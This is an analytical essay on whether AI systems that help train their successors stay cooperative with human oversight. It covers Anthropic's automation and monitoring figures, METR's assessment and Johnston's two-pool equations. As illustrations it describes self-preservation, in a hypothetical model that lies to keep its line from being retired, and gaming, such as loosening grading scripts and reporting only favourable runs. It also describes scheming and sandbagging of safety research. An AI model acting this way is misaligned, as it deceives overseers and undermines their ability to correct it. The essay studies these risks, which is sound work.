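# When AI systems help build their successors: does cooperation persist?

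## What does it mean for an AI system to help build its successor cooperatively?

Artificial intelligence research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People used to do all of it, but since about 2023 the companies that make large language models have given the models more and more of the work. One version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, now helps write the code, prepare the training data and run the tests for the next version. Some observers see this as a sign that fully automated AI R&D is coming, while others see a mundane extension of ordinary software tools. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025, opens with this disagreement.

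Cooperation here means cooperation with human oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system does and to change it, rather than bargaining between AI systems. The extreme case of AI helping to build its successor is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without any human involvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company has not reached that point and that it is not inevitable. They also describe how the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. The reverse could also happen, because a model that helps people inspect and correct the next model leaves them better placed to deal with the one after that.

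### Where a model touches its successor

According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. Each of these jobs gives the current model some influence over a later one. Most of the possible harms could occur without any ill will.

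Claude writes software used to train the next model and to record what happens during training. Helping well means writing code that works and that another engineer can follow. Harmful code might have a logging fault that hides part of a training run, or be so convoluted that nobody has time to read it. Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they go in. By the company's own retrospective count, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But when the same model writes and reviews the code, it may well miss the same faults both times.

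With training data the influence is more direct, because a later model learns to imitate what an earlier one wrote. If the earlier model's examples show an assistant admitting that a task failed, the later model picks up that habit, but it also picks up the habit of reporting success on tests it never ran if the examples show that, even if nobody planned it.

Grading matters because of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Another model often assigns the score. If that grader rewards answers that look finished without checking carefully whether the job was done, the next model learns to produce answers that look finished. AI graders already shape what developers believe about their own systems. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions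 in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model judging success.

AI systems have helped most impressively with experiments. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, Claude agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) worked on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured against the gap between how the weak supervisor performs alone and how the strong model performs after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed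 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. An agent doing such work could do damage by reporting only the runs that came out well, or by putting less effort into safety experiments than into others.

Evaluations are the tests that developers run on a new model to find dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. A model can write far more test scenarios than a human team could. It can also write tests that are too easy, in which case developers release the successor believing it is safe, and then use it to write the next round of tests.

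Anthropic monitors its AI agents while they work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises figures the company published on its own operation in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before execution. Of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a person. A monitor that is slightly too lenient would therefore change which problems developers learn about and correct in the next model.

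### How much of the work AI does now

Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things under similar-sounding names.

The best-known figure is Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given figures of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. In the newest figure, which Rai reports from the stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

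Code volume is a worse guide than share. In June, Anthropic said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The filing puts the multiple for the third quarter at more than 45, as an average per engineer. The two figures may have been calculated differently, and it is hard to believe that useful work per engineer rose anywhere near fivefold from one quarter to the next.

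Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced on September 17, is a better attempt. The company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its R&D work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, though the word overstates the AI's role because a person still chose the task. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5.

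Choosing what to do next is also where the evidence of AI ability is weakest. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. A Claude judge preferred the company's best model's suggestion to the researcher's actual step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's step had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 percent of the time.

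Hours worked are also a less reliable measure than they sound. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, citing Anthropic's October workforce study, reports that agents' work hours passed humans' in March 2026, but also that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. A Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), notes that these hours count computing and tool use, which need not be useful work. It also reports a finding that matters more for oversight, which is that in some teams, reading everything that interactive Claude sessions produce could take more than half the working week.

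OpenAI also posted an update on automating its research in early September, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target and cannot be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

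Ideally, we would measure an AI's contribution to building its successor by how much progress would slow if the AI stopped working. David Johnston uses this measure in the two-pool model, a set of equations for the competition between helpful and harmful AI work that he published in 2026 at the research group EleutherAI. Development reaches what he calls parity when AI labour contributes as much as human labour, so that removing it would roughly halve progress.

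The closest thing to such a measurement comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate is sensitive to method and data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other laboratories.

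At face value, METR's central numbers put Anthropic not far below parity. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise, then without AI the pace would fall to 1.2, a loss of 40 percent. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the loss would be about 23 percent. This arithmetic is rough because it treats the causes as separable. It also starts from a period in which staff already had some help from AI, which would make the true loss larger.

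Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He summarizes METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though the pace could by default accelerate further.

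The employee polls deserve the least weight. In March, staff in Anthropic's research teams estimated their output at about four times the unaided level (the median of 130 answers). In October, users of the best internal model estimated theirs at around twelve times. Infobae reports that METR regarded the October answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

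### Cooperative and uncooperative work

None of these numbers measures whether a model helped or did harm. A model that did 90 percent of the work could have done it well or badly, and we need a definition of cooperation to tell which.

Johnston avoids the word "misaligned", which writers on AI use in many senses, and defines uncooperative work in two parts. First, a sufficiently mature retrospective audit would flag the work as misbehaviour. Such an audit tests an old, unchanged model, along with the software around it and the setting in which it worked, using newer methods than its makers had at the time. Second, the work tends to instil in successors both the misbehaviour and the tendency to pass it on. Work is cooperative if such an audit would clear it and it tends to produce successors whose work is also cooperative in both respects.

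Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder. An auditor would flag this, but it doesn't make the next model more likely to delete folders, so only the first part applies. Now suppose the agent loosens a grading script so that unfinished work scores well. The next model learns to hand in unfinished work, and it may later write loose grading scripts itself. Both parts apply here, and this kind of behaviour can compound.

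The definition does not depend on intention. A model that subverts oversight on purpose does uncooperative work, and so does one that has merely picked up a bad habit, if the habit passes to its successor. Cooperative work also differs from safety research, since an agent that honestly writes ordinary training code which people can inspect is working cooperatively. The share of computing power spent on safety therefore does not measure cooperation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that this share was about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D computing power in a sample week of July 2026, and about 12 percent within the AI-driven part.

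The definition relies on a future audit, so nobody can apply it with certainty today. Johnston accepts this because present audits miss things, and anything they missed would count as cooperative under a definition tied to them. He concedes that the label will be misleading if auditing stops improving or auditors look for the wrong things.

A second difficulty, which seems more serious, is that Johnston calibrates his equations as if all measured misbehaviour propagated itself. Plenty of misbehaviour, such as the deleted folder, satisfies the first part but not the second. Johnston says that his assumption is untrue today but that he expects it to become truer. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, the plain-language companion to the model, also says that uncooperative models and traits are not yet viable without human help. If most misbehaviour continues not to propagate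 itself, the uncooperative part of AI work will stay small, and there will be much less reason for alarm.

Johnston counts tasks rather than sorting whole models into good and bad. Either label would lose information about a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks, and the same model can behave well in one software environment and badly in another. The uncooperative share, written q_u, is the fraction of all AI-development work done by AI that is uncooperative. It can rise by a percentage point without any model becoming uncooperative as a whole. The tasks need weights, however, because one that alters a grading script shapes the next model far more than one that repairs a button, and nobody has yet measured those weights.

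### A share that changes from generation to generation

Once we have a share, we can ask how it changes over time. Mathematicians call a quantity that changes by a fixed rule a dynamical system, and a toy example with invented numbers is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

Suppose that in every generation accidents add 4 percentage points to the uncooperative share. Audits then remove some of the uncooperative work, but cooperative AI does much of the auditing, so audits weaken as the share rises. Let them remove a fraction 0.5 − q_u of it, and nothing once q_u has passed one half. The rule up to that point is:

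next share = q_u + 0.04 − q_u × (0.5 − q_u)

Beyond one half, the share simply gains 4 points per generation until it reaches 100 percent. Three starting points lead to these results:

| Start | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 35% | 33.8% | 30.5% | 26.5% | 16.1% |
| 45% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 60.9% | 80.9% |

A fixed point is a share that the rule leaves unchanged. Ten percent is a fixed point because accidents add 4 points and audits remove four tenths of 10, which is also 4. Forty percent is another because audits there remove only a tenth of 40. If the share rises from 10 to 12 percent, it falls to 11.4 in the next generation and continues back toward 10, so the point at 10 is stable. If it rises from 40 to 41, it reaches 41.3 in the next generation and keeps rising, so the point at 40 is unstable. The third fixed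 point is 100 percent, where no cooperative work remains, and it is also stable.

The basin of attraction of a stable point is the set of starting shares that lead to it. Here, every starting share below 40 percent leads to 10 percent, and every one above 40 leads to 100, so 40 percent is the basin boundary. Starting shares of 39 and 41 percent stay close for several generations, but the first ends at 10 percent and the second at 100. Johnston calls an outcome "endemic" when uncooperative work persists as part of the total, as at 10 percent here, and "uncooperative dominant" when all the work is uncooperative.

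A system can also lose its safe outcome without crossing the boundary, because the boundary can move. If accidents add 6 points per generation instead of the previous 4, the lower fixed point rises to 20 percent and the boundary falls to 30 percent. At 7 points both disappear, and the share climbs to 100 percent from any start. Between 20 and 30 percent, it gains a point or less per generation for about a dozen generations, so anyone who watched only that stretch could easily conclude that it was levelling off.

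## Why might cooperation sustain itself, and why might it decay?

People argued about how AI systems would build their successors long before any system did much of that work. These arguments were mostly in essays and forum posts, without data. Much of the dispute is about whether a fault in one generation tends to shrink or grow in the next.

The best-known case for optimism comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In the narrow sense, an AI system is corrigible if it lets people switch it off and change it. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix any mistakes they made, stay informed about what it does and keep control of their resources. Such a system also helps ensure that later systems do the same, which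 makes it similar to what Johnston calls cooperative.

Most agents with goals would prefer to build successors that share those goals. If such an agent has learned a slightly wrong version of what its developers wanted, it passes that version on, and later generations may add their own errors. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share the goals of the agent's overseer, the person or group it works for. The agent may know those goals only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want its understanding of them improved.

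Suppose a model wrongly believes that its overseer likes short reports. A model attached to short reports would train its successor to write them, whereas a corrigible one would ask the overseer, or at least make the successor's habit easy to change. Christiano concludes that developers don't have to get the first system's goals exactly right, because any system close enough to be corrigible will move towards what its overseers want. Developers are therefore aiming at a broad basin of attraction.

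Christiano argues that training could produce a corrigible agent, one that accepts human correction. The system he has in mind acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for a working off switch, so it only has to predict whether the overseer would object to an action. He thinks it is fairly easy to predict that people object to being misled, and that smarter systems will predict it better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it became smarter and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano answered that the principle would shape how the system reasons, rather than being one more item for it to reconsider.

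He concedes that the argument is a simplification and "not at all formal", and that some small changes to a mind would knock it out of the ravine. Corrigibility that a system learns in training can also fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else it learns.

The argument therefore holds only if AI systems care about what the overseer wants and the errors of training leave that concern intact. Researchers could measure part of this by giving a model control over a small successor's training data and counting how often the model reports its own faults or makes the successor easier to correct. Max Harms, who proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, has complained that essentially nobody has tested his idea, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

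### Whose preferences, and under what conditions?

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, lists some of the faults overseers can have in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). People may give too much weight to the ideology of their day, prefer advisers who agree with them, or fail to see the danger in a message that an AI system has optimized to persuade them. A system that faithfully learns such an overseer's preferences will learn these faults as well. Dai argues that we can call the result safe only if there is a second basin around the overseer's true values, so that people and AI together recover from the people's mistakes. But such a basin would also help a system that tries to learn human values directly and act on them, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility.

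One commenter replied that the second basin is probably broad if people are careful enough, with more room for error in some directions than in others. Another thought that corrigibility at least keeps mistaken values from becoming permanent. Dai doubted both claims. He saw almost nobody working on the problem, and he thought a corrigible AI could help overseers make their mistakes permanent if they had no interest in hearing they were wrong.

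Cooperation can persist even if Dai is right, since a system may support oversight by people whose values are poor. But his point still matters for oversight. If overseers reward agreement, a system that tries to please them may train successors to agree more, and the overseers will then catch fewer errors. Researchers could test whether people get worse at finding planted mistakes after months of work with an AI assistant, though nobody can measure distance from true values.

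Roger Dearnaley is more hopeful than Dai, and more specific than Christiano about what a basin requires. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), he sets three conditions:

- The system must be willing to change whatever it uses to choose between actions, and must remain willing after each change. It cannot decide by consulting its present goals, which will always favour themselves, or the proposed new goals, which will always favour the change.
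- It must want the changes to bring it closer to what people want.
- The system and its developers must together be competent enough that each round of changes does more good than harm.

Dearnaley puts the edge of the basin where a system's concern for its creators balances its self-interest. This balance is unstable, like the uncooperative share of 40 percent in the toy example. A system with somewhat more self-interest may understand the whole argument for correcting it and still refuse correction. He regards this as an obvious way to end up outside the basin, because language models learn from text written by people, who have plenty of self-interest. After some informal questioning, he judged that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was close to the basin but perhaps not quite in it.

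A commenter objected that Dearnaley uses "purpose" in two senses. A system may know that people built it for some purpose without adopting that purpose as its own goal. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a model to act consistently as if its purpose were to do what people want. Developers therefore have to meet his second condition before the basin can help them. Because a system might lie about its motives, he suggests testing in a contained setting whether it actually lets developers reduce its self-interest.

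### One flaw that the system protects

Suppose two hypothetical models are each about to help train a successor. Model A misjudges what its developers want in 5 percent of its tasks, but it has no attachment to its misjudgements. Model B does what they want in 99.99 percent of its tasks, and the only exception is that it does not want them to retire its line of models. By error rate alone, B looks 500 times better.

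When the developers show A its mistakes, A helps by suggesting similar cases, rewriting the training examples and flagging where it is guessing. If every generation removes half of the errors and adds half a percentage point of new ones, an error rate of 5 percent falls to 3, then to 2 and 1.5, and eventually settles at 1 percent.

B helps with ordinary mistakes too. But if the developers ask whether it has any preferences they would want to remove, B would lose what it wants by answering honestly, so it has a reason to lie. It also has a reason to write training examples that pass the exception on, because a successor without the exception might agree to retire the line. The correction rate for this flaw is close to zero. The exception also comes up more often as developers hand more decisions to AI systems, including decisions about which models to keep. It could go from coming up in one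 task in 10,000 to one in 100 without any change in B.

What happens after an error depends far more on whether the flaw gives the system a reason to resist correction than on the size of the error. Christiano similarly argues that if a system accepts correction only because correction serves long-term values it shares with the overseer, a slight difference in those values can turn the two into adversaries.

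A defender of the basin argument can reply that B was never close to corrigible in the sense that matters. I think that's fair, but the argument then depends on how often training produces models like B, and the picture of a ravine doesn't help us estimate that.

### Faults that testing cannot reach

Jeremy Gillen thinks the ravine is the wrong picture. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he argues that the "basin" is an abstract name for the familiar process of engineers testing a design, finding faults and fixing them. Corrigibility matters because a system that resists correction would interfere with that work. The pull towards safety comes from the engineers, and it lasts only as long as they can find and understand the faults.

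His analogy is a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and drag show up on the lake, and the builder soon fixes them. After that, lake tests reveal little more, and the builder needs a theory of waves, rust and strain to predict how the ship will fare on the ocean. For AI, the lake stands for tests of a model that has little control over its situation. The ocean stands for a laboratory where the model has already helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives.

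Gillen thinks machine learning makes the problem worse. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour then disappears from the tests, but developers don't know whether they removed the cause or taught the model to pass. Asking the model won't tell them, since even an honest model can only guess how it will change. Gillen calls this kind of training "near guaranteed to fail".

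In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked why a model couldn't begin to notice a problem and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen partly agreed, saying that a model might, for example, gradually come to believe that it knows more than its overseer and feel obliged to say so. But he expects most such changes to be sudden, because a mind that examines a habit and finds it unhelpful can drop it at once. The commenter pointed out that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with doubts that others could notice, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent comparison. In the same discussion, Dearnaley argued that more capable systems could do more of the alignment work themselves. Gillen replied that he was worried about people's ability to change course, not the amount of work.

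The commenter's objection seriously weakens the "near guaranteed" claim, which rests on Gillen's own attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every test. His narrower claim, that passing tests is weak evidence about very different conditions, is much harder to dispute and can be partly measured. One team could plant a fault that appears only in conditions the usual tests don't cover, a second team could patch whatever it finds, and the first could then check whether the fault survived. Retrospective audits are a similar check, using faults that arose naturally. Gillen would give such results limited weight, because he considers today's models only weak analogies for the systems he fears.

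### Which systems get to have successors?

Developers also choose which systems to build on, and those choices could undo the good that careful systems do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies use many different systems, new systems inherit data, designs and behaviour from old ones (including when an AI system designs or trains its successor), and companies copy whatever works best.

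Hendrycks then argues that uncooperative systems will often work best. If one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it, the rival's agents have more options. They will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy them. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads them at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for people to interpret.

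A little arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Let s be the share of systems with the weaker constraint, and let r be how often developers copy them relative to the others. Then:

next share = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

Starting from 10 percent, with invented values of r:

| Relative copying rate r | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 21.7% | 40.8% | 81.0% |
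| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A modest advantage or disadvantage is enough to make a variant take over or nearly disappear. Johnston's self-propagation rate has a similar effect in the two-pool model.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary theory that splits the change in a trait's average into two parts, one from unequal copying and one from differences between each original and its copies. His argument is about unequal copying and Christiano's is about the differences, so both could be right. With r at 1.2, the share of faulty systems rises from 10 to 11.8 percent in one generation. If the developers and their AI systems corrected about 15 percent of the faulty successors, the share would return to 10 percent.

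The main reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. It accepts that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but points out that these don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, and breeders have used this to make many breeds gentle and obedient. AI developers likewise decide which systems to train, copy and release. If they reject systems that deceive them, deception is a disadvantage and r falls below 1.

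Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also answer the worry that competition will force developers to accept dangerous systems, pointing out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and that its designers understand it less well.

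The aviation example helps the two philosophers' argument less than it seems to, because everybody notices a plane crash. Breeders and customers can select only on what they see. As Darwin remarks in a passage the philosophers quote, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who reject every model they catch deceiving them will keep both the honest models and any that deceive them without getting caught.

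Boudry and Friederich also object that this argument threatens to assume what it should prove, since a system that hides its selfish aims must already have them. And for natural selection to be the cause, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers ever selecting effectively against it. Their objection works well against the idea that selection creates a drive for power, but less well against uncooperative work in Johnston's sense, which requires no motive. For example, a loose grading script can spread through a company simply because models trained with it get good scores. Harris proves formal theorems about selection among self-designing AI systems.

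They agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources, selection could produce the ruthless systems he describes. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry adds that it is strange for writers on AI risk to neglect evolution, a proven way of producing selfish creatures. But the 2025 paper also argues that selection would still not be blind if AI systems improved themselves, because they would plan their own development. That is true but not very comforting, since domestication was reassuring because people did the choosing. When the paper was written, it could still say that GPT-4 was not bringing about GPT-5 on its own. People still decide which models Anthropic releases, but Claude now leads part of the work that produces them.

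Hendrycks's argument requires r to be above 1, while Boudry and Friederich's requires it to be below 1. A company could estimate r from its own records by comparing how often it reused training data, graders and models that audits later found faulty with how often it reused sound ones.

### Can cooperative systems keep pace?

Christiano returned to the contest between good and bad systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetrical game can sometimes do at least as well as an opponent by copying the opponent's strategy. The assumption is that people with AI systems on their side could match any strategy that an AI system with bad goals and similar resources could use to gain lasting influence. If it holds, and cooperative systems begin with 90 percent of the resources, they should keep roughly 90 percent of the influence.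 This corresponds to the middle row of the table (r = 1).

Christiano offered this as an assumption to examine, and he discussed ways it could fail. For example, aligned AI may be harder to build than unaligned AI. People are also physically fragile and vulnerable to threats and manipulation in ways that an AI system may not be.

In AI development, cooperative systems have to do work that people can inspect, and inspection takes time, as the reading load on some Anthropic teams shows. Uncooperative work that nobody notices avoids some of this delay. Cooperative systems can't avoid it the same way, because hiding work from overseers would make them uncooperative. But people can give cooperative systems more computing power and shut down the others, a power that no player has in a symmetrical game. Developers could measure the burden of inspection by running the same projects with and without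 full inspection and comparing the time, expense and quality of the results.

How much work people can hand over to AI systems depends on whether those systems can also do safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks there is a realistic chance that they can, and that success would matter enormously because safety work could then speed up along with everything else. He worries most about how to evaluate the research. People can judge it by its output or by the process that produced it, and both are difficult when it concerns how future systems will behave in conditions nobody can yet test.

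He distinguishes empirical alignment research, whose experiments others can check, from conceptual research, where even experts disagree about what counts as progress. Empirical research should be easier to automate safely, and its results might then give people better tools for checking conceptual research. Anthropic's trial on weak models supervising stronger ones fits this pattern, because the Claude agents had a clear score to improve.

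Carlsmith treats scheming as a separate danger. A scheming system pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later, and it might sabotage safety research or deliberately do it poorly. Better evaluation helps here too, though the system would be trying to fool its evaluators. Even with honest systems, safety research could come too late if AI learned to automate the rest of AI research first, or if companies gave safety research too little time and computing power.

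His hopeful case depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research that they did not do themselves. Researchers could test this now by giving reviewers a set of AI-written safety studies, some with serious errors planted in them, and counting how many of the errors they catch.

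## How can the contest be put into equations?

Much of the dispute about successors is over how large certain quantities are. Christiano expects cooperative systems to correct faults faster than they add new ones, Gillen expects the faults that matter to escape every test, and Hendrycks expects faulty systems to spread faster than sound ones. David Johnston's two-pool model has a symbol for each of these quantities and a rule for how it affects the others. Anyone who disagrees with an estimate can change it and see whether the outcome changes.

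The model comes from a report on EleutherAI's blog, not a peer-reviewed paper. Johnston is its main author, with substantial help from AI systems. He specified the structure and examined most of the key assumptions. ChatGPT handled the mathematics and shared the other tasks with Claude, and the two drafted many sections that Johnston then rewrote. The equations changed several times before publication. In the project's public drafting log, *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* (2026), davidoj recorded that drafts from June 2026 gave a long-run uncooperative share of about 32 percent, then 21 percent, then 100 percent under the calibration closest to the final one. The published figure is about 25 percent. Some of the inputs changed too, so the equations don't account for all of that movement, but the movement is a good reason to look closely at the equations' assumptions.

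### The workforce

The model divides all the labour that goes into building AI systems into human labour, which Johnston writes as H_0, and AI labour, A. AI labour consists of cooperative labour, A_c, and uncooperative labour, A_u. At parity, A equals H_0. If A is twice H_0, taking AI away would cut progress by two thirds.

This treats AI labour as a substitute for human labour. In practice some tasks need both, and a project can wait a long time for one person's judgement however many agents it runs.

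The equations use ratios to total AI labour:

q_u = A_u / A

q_c = A_c / A = 1 − q_u

q_h = H_0 / A

The human ratio q_h can be larger than 1. Johnston starts it at 5, so AI labour begins at a fifth of human labour.

The model has no calendar. One unit of time passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or roughly 1.44 doublings. A prime (′) marks a rate of change per unit. Human labour has the simplest rule:

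q_h′ = −q_h

Johnston keeps human labour constant, so q_h falls only because AI labour grows, halving every time AI labour doubles. If companies hired more researchers as they grew, q_h would fall more slowly.

### Leakage and self-propagation

Uncooperative work can arise by accident or by inheritance. Leakage is the accidental part:

L_k = k_cu × q_c + k_hu × q_h

Here k_cu is the leakage rate of cooperative AI systems and k_hu is the rate for people. Johnston's central estimate for both is 0.062, which means that about 6 percent of the effort that goes into the next generation ends up as uncooperative work. For example, an honest engineer might write a grading script with a loophole, or a model that behaved well in training might generalise badly to an unfamiliar task. At a rate of 1, all the effort to produce cooperative AI would produce uncooperative AI instead.

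Johnston keeps both rates constant, though he gives a plausible reason why leakage might rise. An AI system asked to do well on a set of benchmarks has little to gain by misbehaving, but one asked to increase the company's share of the market for AI agents has more to gain, since honesty and careful risk assessments may slow it down. As developers give AI systems broader goals, more of those goals will conflict with oversight. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how people might lose control of AI, leakage jumps sharply, then falls again once developers become more careful. Johnston thinks leakage changes too little in his model and too much in the scenario.

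The inherited part comes from uncooperative work that already exists. Adding it to leakage gives all the uncooperative work that would enter the next generation if nobody corrected any of it:

G_u = L_k + k_uu × q_u

The self-propagation rate k_uu compares how well uncooperative and cooperative work reproduce themselves. New training pipelines reuse old code, data and conventions, so a bad habit can persist unintentionally because nobody replaced the file that caused it. An uncooperative system could also shape its successor's training on purpose.

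Johnston sets k_uu to 1. In the short run, he argues, both kinds of work persist mainly through this sort of momentum. In the long run, Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests that cooperative systems can copy whatever works for uncooperative ones. Neither argument is strong, as Johnston acknowledges. Poisoning a dataset may take far less effort than building a model, which would favour uncooperative systems, but they would also have to work covertly and with less human help. Even at k_uu = 1, uncooperative systems have a slight advantage, because cooperative AI labour loses a fraction k_cu of its own reproduction to leakage.

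Johnston is least satisfied with the model's treatment of leakage and self-propagation. In his companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, he says it is unclear how far self-propagation will rise from today's "almost none". He puts little weight on the model's results as predictions because they are very sensitive to both rates.

### What happens to work that developers correct

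Developers and cooperative AI systems correct a fraction O_fix of the uncooperative work before it can shape the next generation. The remainder gets through:

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × G_u

In this model, a fix applies to the whole production process, whether developers patch the training data, add a filter, revise a reward signal or restrict how people may use the system. Johnston therefore applies the same fraction to new leakage and to inherited misbehaviour. He notes that this may be too generous, because leakage probably arises most often in new kinds of work, where old fixes are less likely to help.

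The corresponding equation for cooperative production has three terms:

F_c = (1 − k_cu) × q_c + (1 − k_hu) × q_h + (1 − δ) × O_fix × G_u

Cooperative AI systems and people contribute whatever they don't leak. The last term is uncooperative work that developers have corrected and turned to good use. The destruction fraction δ is the part of the corrected work that they lose altogether. It depends on the method:

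- A filter that blocks an output throws the work away, so δ is close to 1.
- Retraining can leave a model just as capable but without the fault, so δ is close to 0.
- Having a model redo suspicious work under tighter restrictions saves some of it, and Johnston puts δ at about one half.

Adding the two kinds of production gives the total:

F = F_c + F_u = q_c + q_h + k_uu × q_u − δ × O_fix × G_u

Leakage and redirected work cancel out of the total because they only move work from one pool to the other. Destroyed work does not cancel out, so heavy filtering slows overall progress. Johnston has no direct measurement of δ and uses 0.7, but varying it from 0 to 1 made little difference to his results.

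One remark in the EleutherAI post conflicts with these equations. It gives the surviving part of the inherited work as (k_uu − O_fix) × q_u, but the post's model reference implies (1 − O_fix) × k_uu × q_u. The formulas agree when k_uu is 1. If k_uu were 1.35 and O_fix 0.28, the remark would give 1.07 × q_u and the reference 0.97 × q_u, a small difference that compounds over many generations. An earlier draft in davidoj's log has the same expression as the remark, so the remark is probably left over from that draft.

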